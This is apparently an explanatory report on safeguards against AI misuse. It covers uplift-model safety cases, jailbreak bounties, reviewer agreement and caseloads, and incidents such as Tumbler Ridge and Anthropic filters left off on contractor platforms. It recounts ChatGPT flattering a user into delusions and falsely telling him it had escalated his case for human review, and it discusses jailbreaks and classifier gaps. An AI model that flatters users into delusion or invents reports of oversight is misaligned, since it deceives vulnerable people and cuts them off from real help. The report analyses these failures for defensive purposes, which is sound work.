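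The result is E(*r*), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. An "uplift model" then turns that time into an estimate of risk:

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long different attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. If an attacker would make *Q* requests a day with an unprotected model, the safeguards delay their progress:

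*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + E(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs 200 answers and asks for two a day, so the project takes 100 days without safeguards. Finishing it gives a 10% chance of success, and stopping earlier gives none. If 20 people try each year and eight would keep going for 100 days, the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. If getting past the safeguards takes another 150 days, and only one of the 20 would keep going for 250, expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If there would be 0.05 successes a year without any AI assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.05 and the unprotected one would have added 0.75. The developer multiplies the added successes by the expected damage from each and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

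The developer keeps testing after launch and promises to fix a growing risk within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the limit. Under the simulation's assumptions, a fix within a month would come soon enough.

### Where the safety case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they might do, and there is little data on any of these for very rare crimes.

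The fixed number of attempts is probably one of the model's weakest assumptions. News of a working jailbreak could persuade more people to try, just when the safeguards are least effective. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A real attacker might skip a blocked request or split it into pieces that look harmless. A third doubtful assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. The assistant might also help someone do something they could never have done alone.

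The approach works much better against long projects than quick ones. The shopper who wants to poison a dog needs only one good answer, so taking a month to fix the fault is far too slow, and bans for repeated attempts may never apply. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for threats that need only a few requests.

### Anthropic's argument for its own layers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a similar argument about real products. One part covers the risk that people with limited resources might use Claude to make known chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic judged "very low but not negligible".

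Anthropic assumes that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that keeps working without making the model's answers much worse. The real-time filters are supposed to make such jailbreaks rare. A bug bounty with more than 100 active participants a month and payments of up to $45,000 is supposed to find them before an attacker does. Contractors search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen keys. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from the filters, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company.

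Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. At that rate, someone who needed help on 20 separate days might have to wait 100 to 200 days. By February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than it predicted, but fixing the ones it found privately had taken longer than it hoped. Its contractors had also found none for sale, though Anthropic admitted this might be because they couldn't get into the places where people sell them.

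Offline monitoring, which checks conversations afterwards, had become a minor part of the argument. Anthropic's May 2025 plan included more powerful offline classifiers to identify jailbreaks, but by February it had "de-emphasized" them because the results weren't actionable enough. This weakened one of the few layers that could find jailbreaks the filters missed in ordinary traffic. Anthropic later argued for keeping logs for 30 days, which suggests that it came to value this kind of detection more.

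The contractor chats showed that the February report had left out the feedback platforms, where the filters were off at the time. Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the filters blocked the same things everywhere. In August, Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said other, similar faults were now more likely.

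Another weakness Mowshowitz drew from the August report is that UK AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels were. If so, a bug bounty that turns up few jailbreaks is weaker evidence of strong filters than it looks. He also doubted that an attacker always needs long-term help, and Anthropic accepts that it would be less confident if short conversations were enough.

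METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it (METR, 2026). METR also reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Neither review assessed the filters, access controls or bug bounty, so METR's agreement shouldn't count as support for the argument about misuse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but hadn't requested one for the August report when it came out.

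### How much does human review add?

Neither the example safety case nor Anthropic's argument about misuse compares a service with human review to the same service without it. Clymer and colleagues measure the delay from bans, for example, but don't estimate how many wrongful bans reviewers would prevent or how many attackers they would let go.

A fair test would randomly assign half of the flagged cases to human reviewers and half to an automatic decision, with the same filters and penalties for both groups. Experts who didn't know which group a case came from would then judge every decision. The company would also need to follow the accounts for some months to see whether human review led to less abuse or just to fewer complaints. To measure any effect on false negatives, the experts would also have to read some unflagged traffic.

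Comparing Microsoft's ordinary customers with those who have switched off human review would be easier but less reliable. Microsoft chooses which customers can switch it off, so those customers may well have been less likely to cause trouble anyway.

Even without such a test, the way the layers fit together sets some limits. Reviewers who read only what a filter flags can't raise its recall, though they can greatly improve precision if they judge the flagged cases more accurately than the filter does. Recall can improve only if the filter is later made better or if reviewers also receive material from a source other than its flags.

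## Do human reviewers judge reliably, and can they keep up?

Human reviewers agree fairly well about plainly harmful material but much less about borderline cases, where filters most need human review. Reviewers may also face far more cases than they can read. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless chat in 200, a large service could need several hundred people a day just to review the flagged chats.

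### Measuring agreement

Most flagged prompts have no known correct label, so researchers usually measure whether reviewers agree with one another. The simplest measure of this inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way when working separately. Raw agreement can be high simply because nearly all the items are harmless, which made it almost useless to OpenAI's filter team in 2022.

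Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both reviewers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, label 100 difficult cases and then 100 prompts from ordinary traffic.

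| | Difficult cases | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45 | 2 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 88 |
| Only Ana says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the ordinary traffic, each of the two reviewers calls seven of the 100 prompts harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" about 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07) and "harmless" about 86.5% of the time (0.93 × 0.93), so they would agree on 87% of the prompts. They actually agree on 90%, which is barely better. Of the 12 prompts that at least one reviewer calls harmful, they agree on two.

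Kappa is unstable when harmful items are this rare. If Ana and Ben had agreed on four harmful prompts instead of two, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.39. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the share of harmful items. Kappa also doesn't measure whether reviewers are right, since two people who learned the same bad rule may agree perfectly.

### How often do people agree?

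The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI's October 2025 update agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability but didn't report kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians marked half of the answers as undesirable, and 0.23 to 0.39 if they marked a quarter.

The figure comes from psychiatrists and psychologists judging difficult conversations, so it doesn't mean that reviewers disagree about a quarter of all cases. They were also judging the model's answers, whereas someone reviewing flagged accounts has to judge what the user intended. Disagreement does less damage in a study than in a single case, because strict and lenient raters partly cancel out in the average over the more than 1,800 answers they reviewed, while a user who faces a ban may get only one reviewer.

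*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa for a task closer to a reviewer's job. People labelled prompts that a strong filter had got wrong, so many of the prompts were borderline. On the 225 prompts labelled by two or more people, the kappa for harmful versus harmless was 0.55. A filter trained on the new labels had an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 80.0 for the same prompts with their original labels. The score was 82.2 when the labellers also described what the user seemed to want. These gains are small, but they suggest that people's labels can improve a filter even when they often disagree.

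*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of conversations with enough ratings for each one to study disagreement between raters. Most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. In the part of the collection that the paper describes most fully, 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe.

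In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Most of these were conversations that only the experts called unsafe (30% of the total, compared with 4% that only the crowd did). A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote would have let through about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

The crowd could still be right. The experts belonged to the group that writes the rating guidelines, so they were well placed to judge whether an answer broke the rules, but they had no special authority on whether ordinary people would find it harmful.

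Ratings can also depend on who the raters are. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful on average than men did, both to themselves and to others. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that the backgrounds of paid online workers affected how they labelled election-related posts. In DICES, which group agreed most depended on the measure. White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer, and Latine raters by a standard reliability measure.

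### Mistakes, vague rules and real disagreement

When two reviewers disagree, one of them may have been careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Much disagreement remained, and they concluded that more work was needed to tell sincere differences from rater error, bad task design and poor-quality items.

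Having several people review each case can correct careless mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But using three reviewers triples the work, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

Other disagreements come from the rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, point out that a single label often mixes two questions: whether the user intended harm, and whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. Suppose the shopper asks how to poison the neighbour's dog and the assistant refuses. One reviewer marks the chat harmful because of the request, and another marks it harmless because the shopper learned nothing, though they may agree completely about what happened. Two separate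 labels would remove the disagreement and let the hardware chain see whether it has a troublesome shopper or a faulty assistant.

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wrote much longer rules to settle such cases in advance. Their rules on harassment alone run to over 300 lines. People then applied the rules to 392 test conversations. A group of three people failed to agree unanimously on 30.1% of conversations for non-violent crime, but only 4.3% for harassment and 2.3% for hate speech.

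Berlin and Swanda looked at cases where most human reviewers disagreed with most of a group of AI models, and found two recurring human errors. Reviewers filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime, although both could apply. They also reacted to alarming words without applying the written test, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda expect better training to reduce the second error, but argue that retraining everyone after each rule change would cost too much.

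Reviewers would still disagree sometimes even if the rules were perfect and they paid full attention. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports generally strong agreement among people rating how harmful AI models' responses were, but they disagreed more about some models' responses than others', which the researchers took as a sign that those responses were ambiguous. A rule can also leave a lot to judgment, even when every reviewer knows it well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI's threshold for a police referral before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Two sensible people can read the same chat and disagree about whether the risk is "imminent".

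A company can partly separate these causes by giving reviewers some old cases again without telling them. A reviewer who changes their answer was probably careless or unsure. If Ana and Ben each repeat their earlier, opposite answers, they either understand the rule differently or disagree about the harm, and asking them for reasons should show which. Adding reviewers wouldn't settle the disagreement, but the company can rewrite the rule or have someone with the authority to do so choose between the two views.

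### Fifty thousand flags a day

Even excellent reviewers can only judge what they have time to read. A hypothetical service has 10 million chats a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of the harmful ones. It also wrongly flags some harmless chats, and the share of harmless chats it flags is its false-positive rate. The table shows how the reviewers' workload depends on that rate if each flagged chat takes three minutes to review.

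| | 0.5% false-positive rate | 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless chats flagged | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| Total flagged | About 50,900 | About 5,900 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 1.8% | 15% |
| Reviewer hours per day | About 2,545 | About 295 |
| Reviewers on duty, at six hours of reading each | About 420 | About 50 |

Both filters catch the same 900 chats, but the less accurate one needs more than eight times as many reviewers. A team that works five days a week needs 40% more staff to cover all seven.

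Three minutes a case is a guess, though a reasonable one for short chats. The median time in DICES was two minutes for conversations of at most five turns. OpenAI's safety reviewers also look at surrounding conversations and past behaviour, which could take much longer. At ten minutes a case, the better filter would create about 980 hours of work a day and the worse one about 8,500.

The false-positive rates are also guesses. Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged 0.05% of real queries, but it covers a narrow subject. A service that also looks for fraud, threats and child abuse will have several filters, each adding to the number of flagged queries.

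Harmful or worrying chats may also be more common than the one in 10,000 assumed here. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If the same share applied to the 10 million chats, there would be 5,000 such chats a day. A filter with 90% recall would flag 4,500 of these, and reading them would take 225 hours, even with no false alarms. People would probably not need to read every one, since the right response is often for the model to reply kindly and offer a helpline.

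Suppose the service has ten reviewers who together can read 1,200 cases a day. If they pick flagged cases at random, they reach about 183 of the 900 harmful chats with the better filter and about 21 with the worse one.

With the better filter, the backlog would grow by 4,700 cases a day and reach 141,000 after 30 days. If reviewers read cases in order of arrival, a new case would then wait nearly four months, far too long if somebody is in danger. A small team therefore has to read the most urgent cases first, and another automatic system usually ranks them. A case that the system rates as mild may never reach a person.

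### OpenAI's review team

*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that is supposed to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. The Pulitzer Center, a US non-profit that supports journalism, backed the investigation.

The caseload arithmetic makes the central claim plausible, since ten reviewers would fall behind even with a very good filter and only 10 million chats a day. How far behind a team is depends on how many people it has, how many flags they receive and how long a typical case waits. A team that is slow on average can still handle emergencies quickly. For example, OpenAI aims to complete reviews for its Trusted Contact feature in under an hour, though that target doesn't show how long reviews actually take.

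OpenAI presents a small review team as a benefit for privacy. In a post opposing The New York Times' demand for users' chats, it described plans for fully automated detection, under which only serious misuse and critical risks might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". With a smaller team, fewer strangers see private conversations, but the service relies more on automated systems to flag the right ones, and reviews take longer if those systems flag too many.

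Reviewers can miss a problem because they are not looking for it, and a bigger team would not fix that. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a period when OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it missed how widespread disturbing conversations had become.

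Cox reported in 2026 that hundreds of contractors read real chats to rate ChatGPT's answers. Because their job is to rate answers, their number is weak evidence of how many people are available to help a user in danger.

### An AI model as first reviewer

AI models can read 50,000 chats a day, which is one reason a company might, like Microsoft, have a model read flagged material before any employee does. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models also apply labels more consistently than people. When Berlin and Swanda gave three models the same rules as their human labellers, the models were not unanimous on 84 conversations per 1,000 for non-violent crime, compared with 301 for the people (about 33 and 118 conversations in the test set). For harassment, the test-set counts were nearly the same, at about 15 for the models and 17 for the people.

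The comparison somewhat favours the models. Berlin and Swanda developed the rules by having AI models apply them and rewriting the parts on which the models disagreed. They used other data for this, so the models hadn't seen the test, but the process produced rules that suit models, and nobody rewrote them in the same way to suit people.

Models still disagree quite often when the rules are less detailed. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models, even pairs from the same family, gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from a public dataset. A company that replaces its first reviewer with a newer model may therefore change many decisions even if its policy stays the same.

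Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how harmful 23 models and a group of people rated various stereotypes. The models' scores for the same stereotype varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.61 compared with 1.00. Yet Google's Gemini and Gemma models consistently rated stereotypes as less harmful than people did, by up to about one point, while several OpenAI models came close to the human ratings or slightly above them. If a company used three Gemini models as independent reviewers, the three might agree closely while all being more lenient than people.

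*IndicSafe* (2026) had human annotators check 5% of the safety labels that GPT-4o had given in South Asian languages. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.64. It was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and lowest for prompts meant to be tricky or ambiguous (0.56), where a service would most want a reliable second opinion. The average rose to 0.67 with partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe". This is decent agreement, similar to that between people on hard prompts.

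In the caseload example, suppose an AI reviewer correctly clears 90% of the less accurate filter's false alarms and sends 95% of the flagged harmful chats to people. That leaves people about 5,850 cases and cuts their review time from 2,545 hours to 293, about the same reduction as switching to the better filter. But the AI reviewer also wrongly clears 45 harmful chats, so recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

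Those 45 would be hard to find because they make up only one in 1,000 of the roughly 45,000 chats that the AI reviewer has cleared. If an employee spent 15 hours rechecking 300 of the cleared chats at random, there would be about a 74% chance of finding no mistakes, and the company might wrongly conclude that the AI reviewer had cleared no harmful chats. The company would do better to add chats that experts already know to be harmful and count how many the AI reviewer clears.

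Sending reviewers only the model's low-confidence cases has a similar weakness. This works well if the model is usually right when its confidence is high, but reviewers never see its high-confidence mistakes unless the company also has them check some high-confidence decisions.

### Do reviewers defer to the machine's label?

When a case reaches a human reviewer, the reviewer may already know how the software classified it. Google's and Microsoft's reviewers can confirm or correct an automatic classification, which suggests that they see it before making their own decision. People sometimes accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it in pilots and doctors, among others.

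The effect could be large for a busy reviewer. Suppose reviewers working without the machine's label would notice 90% of its mistakes. If they see the label and accept it without checking in half of all cases, they'll notice only 45%. Their agreement with the machine will also rise, so a manager who looks only at agreement might think the system has improved.

Low precision could instead make reviewers too quick to dismiss flags. With the less accurate filter, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 98% of the time. A reviewer who has just seen 50 false alarms in a row may be slow to recognise a real case.

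When the model applies a rule more accurately than a tired reviewer, the service makes better decisions if the reviewer defers to it. But the reviewer then adds little, and the company shouldn't count the review as an independent check.

A company can test whether reviewers defer to the machine's label by hiding it in a random share of cases. If reviewers agree with the model much more often when they can see its label, they are probably deferring to it. To find out whether this makes their decisions worse, the company needs experts to judge the same cases without seeing the model's label or the reviewers' decisions. It could also give reviewers a few cases with deliberately wrong labels, as long as nobody acts on the results. In research, human labels can't serve as an independent test of a model if the people who made them saw its answers first.

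### What the work does to reviewers

The best-known accounts of the harm this work can do come from Kenya. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME that OpenAI had relied on outsourced workers there to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers, employed by Sama, labelled disturbing text so that OpenAI could train a filter. *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*, Popular Science's summary of TIME's findings, reported that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, said they worked well beyond their assigned hours, and read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day. Some described the work as torture, and the distress lasted.

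TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes how Richard Mathenge led a team in Nairobi that labelled explicit text nine hours a day, five days a week. It put the pay at less than $1 an hour, below TIME's range. At 150–250 passages per nine-hour day, a worker would have two to four minutes for each, about the same pace as in the caseload example.

Sama's workers reportedly had access to counsellors and still suffered, so the counselling wasn't enough for them. That doesn't show counselling is useless, since it might have been hard to get during a shift or too little for that much exposure, and some workers might have been worse off without it. A fair test would compare similar reviewers with different amounts of support and follow them after they leave, because those who cope worst may quit early and be missing from a company's staff surveys.

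Shorter shifts reduce each reviewer's exposure to disturbing material but spread the same total over more people. If reviewers read for four hours a day instead of six, the service with the better filter needs about 74 people on duty instead of about 50. Shorter shifts help a lot if the last two hours of a long day cause most of the harm, but more people may suffer if a few terrible cases cause most of it.

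A more accurate filter exposes each reviewer to more harmful material. A reviewer who reads 120 cases in six hours sees about two harmful ones with the less accurate filter and about 18 with the better one. An AI first reviewer has much the same effect, because it also removes mostly harmless chats from the queue. The company needs far fewer reviewers, but the work is more distressing for each of them. Some false alarms are upsetting too, such as violent fiction or a harmless user's account of abuse. A target of 120 cases a day that was bearable before an upgrade could become too much after it.

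Blurring an image until the reviewer chooses to see it can spare them some detail, if the outline is enough for a decision. This doesn't work for text, because the reviewer has to read the words to judge them. An AI model could summarise a chat or show only the passage that led to the flag, but the reviewer would then be judging the model's version of the chat. A summary could easily leave out the line that shows whether a message was a joke.

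## What have failures in live services shown?

Several of the best-documented failures had little to do with filter accuracy. OpenAI's system flagged the chats of a future school shooter eight months before she attacked, and people at the company reviewed them. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used. In two other cases, no effective action was taken, in one after a ChatGPT user's own report and in the other after allegedly hundreds of automatic flags.

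### Tumbler Ridge: a ban, but no call to the police

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that, from what OpenAI could see in June, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

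The account got far more attention than most flagged chats do. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain this failure, though it may cause others.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. Once her name was public, it found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed,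 and gave the police that account too.

The failure occurred at the referral decision. The reviewers may well have applied the rule correctly, because an attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, and she may not have planned it yet. If so, the rule was at fault, and more careful reviewers would have reached the same decision.

The ban also had a drawback because it closed the account through which OpenAI had noticed her, and her second account apparently started with a clean record. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe the prompts on that account, so it's unclear whether catching them would have produced a stronger warning.

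OpenAI has since loosened the rule. Its criteria now account for users who may be close to violence even if they never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police.

That is a big concession, and the timing is awkward. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may already have had looser criteria before the shooting. If it did, it evidently didn't apply them to an account it had already banned. A company that loosens its referral criteria has good reason to review the cases that narrowly missed the old ones, but O'Leary's letter doesn't include such a review among OpenAI's commitments.

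OpenAI's commitments include direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. OpenAI also promised to reassess the thresholds at which its software flags violence. That could help in other cases, but in this one the software had already flagged the violent content.

### What the lawsuits add

The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported in September that witnesses to the shooting had filed 30 new lawsuits. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said the lawsuits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation. On 21 September the province also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in San Francisco. The province wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence, and damages to help it recover. Its costs include mental health care and a replacement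 for the school.

The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny, the province bases this on OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban and the lack of a referral, but Altman's part in the decision remains an allegation.

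If the allegation is true, the staff who knew the case thought it serious enough to report, and the problem was that leaders could overrule them. Rewriting the criteria would then be only part of the remedy. OpenAI could also let its safety team refer a case without senior approval, or at least require leaders to record why they overruled the team.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible but not certain, because the police would have needed to take the tip seriously, find grounds to act and do something whose effect lasted for eight months.

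The police might also have connected the tip with other warning signs. The Decoder reports that the shooter had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform, and joined online discussions of videos by gun enthusiasts. OpenAI's reviewers probably knew about neither. This is one of the best arguments for a referral, because each company sees only part of what someone does and the police can look for the rest.

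Outsiders still can't judge how alarming the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats were. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it is cooperating with the police investigation, so the police may have seen more than the province has.

The two sides also disagree about what has changed since. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised, despite Altman's public apologies. O'Leary described some changes as already made in February. OpenAI's internal records could presumably settle this, if the case gets far enough for a court to see them.

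### The argument for a high threshold

In hindsight, OpenAI should have called the police, but in June 2025 its staff didn't know which of the people typing violent things into ChatGPT would hurt someone. Many of them are writing fiction, playing a game or venting anger, and some are frightened by their own thoughts. O'Leary argued that OpenAI also has to protect the privacy of the vast majority who use its products responsibly.

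To illustrate the possible drawbacks of a looser rule, suppose hypothetically that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent chats, and that five of those users will go on to attack someone.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 50 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers referred | 2 | 4 |
| Other people referred | 48 | 996 |

The looser rule identifies two more attackers and reports 948 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 474 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept 474 short conversations with a police officer for a good chance of stopping a school shooting. They might not accept 474 visits by armed officers, especially since such visits can be dangerous for people in a mental health crisis. The police might also start to treat OpenAI's tips as routine if 249 out of every 250 were false alarms.

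Police referrals can also harm users who are never referred. If users learn that mentioning a dark thought to ChatGPT can lead to a police visit, some will stop mentioning such thoughts, and ChatGPT then can't calm them down or suggest where to get help.

These are good reasons not to refer every violent chat to the police, and certainly not to let software do it alone, but they are weaker reasons for not reporting this account. Several employees who knew about the chats already thought the police should be told, so reporting them would have affected the privacy of one person, whose case had alarmed trained staff. OpenAI could also have asked an outside expert in violent behaviour for a second opinion, much as it now does in difficult cases.

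### Anthropic's feedback platforms: filters that weren't running

The gap at Anthropic began when a setting meant only for internal use somehow also applied to the contractors' 133 million exchanges, turning off both the filters' blocking and their logging. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of the 50,000 people involved could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

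The failure came before detection, because nobody had made sure that the filters were working on this traffic. It was easy to overlook, since a filter may record nothing either because it isn't working or because there is nothing to record.

A simple alarm for a lack of flags might have caught it. The contractors produced roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would have meant about 200 flags a day at that volume. Even if the true rate was 100 times lower, there would have been about two a day, so a week with none would have been a strong sign that something had broken. The true rate was probably higher than on ordinary traffic, since some of the contractors were red teaming the model.

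Anthropic's later search found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from its own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Anthropic read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk of real-world harm.

The red-teaming transcripts perhaps deserved more suspicion. In a footnote described by The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have given them an excuse to ask about biological weapons, and their chats could easily have ended up among the 378. Staff read only a random 8% of these. If one malicious contractor had produced three of the transcripts, the sample would have had a 78% chance of missing all three.

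Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short, because it assumes an attacker would need help over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a long series of questions over separate conversations that each looked fairly harmless.

Anthropic is probably still right that no harm came of it. Very few people try to make such weapons, and a contractor had no obvious way of knowing that the filters would be off. But the outcome is weak evidence of how good the protection was. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical safeguard, which also disabled the safeguard's logging, isn't minor whatever the result.

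Anthropic has good reason to suspect that it has other, similar faults. Mowshowitz quotes an example from Anthropic's August report. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI misbehaviour out of Claude's training data were set up wrongly and let them through for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

Mowshowitz adds that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers altogether, rather than found a jailbreak that worked against them. Thousands of hours of red teaming can show that a filter is hard to beat where it is running, but they provide no evidence that it is running everywhere.

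### Allan Brooks: a report that got nowhere

In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. It also told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. OpenAI had withdrawn its overly flattering update at the end of April, so restoring the earlier version evidently hadn't solved the problem. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission.

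After nearly a month, Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to warn OpenAI. He first told ChatGPT, which replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. When he asked whether this was true, ChatGPT answered that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later it described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

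ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or detect whether an automatic system has flagged a chat. Such an answer can do harm because someone who believes they have reported a problem has little reason to report it again. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team as well. He described the severe psychological effect on him, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might come to harm. After some automated messages, he got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about AI models making things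 up, with a suggestion to click thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote a third time, attaching excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had dealt with the details.

The suggestion to use the thumbs-down button did not fit Brooks's complaint, because a click marks one answer and he was reporting a pattern that had built up over weeks. He would also have been unlikely to click it while he still believed what ChatGPT told him.

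Here, the service failed to get the user's report to somebody who could act on it. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because support teams receive an enormous number of questions and many staff aren't equipped to help people in crisis. He recommends staffing the teams properly. He also suggests giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. That should be much cheaper than hiring, and it would at least stop people from relying on reports that don't exist.

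Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This is good evidence that software could have detected the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag in May 2025 and ignored it. OpenAI's investigators reportedly weren't searching for signs of psychological distress before such cases became widely known.

OpenAI's October 2025 update, which clinicians helped develop, improved how ChatGPT answers people with symptoms of psychosis or mania. The update should make a case like this less likely to begin, but it does not help someone whose report gets a standard reply.

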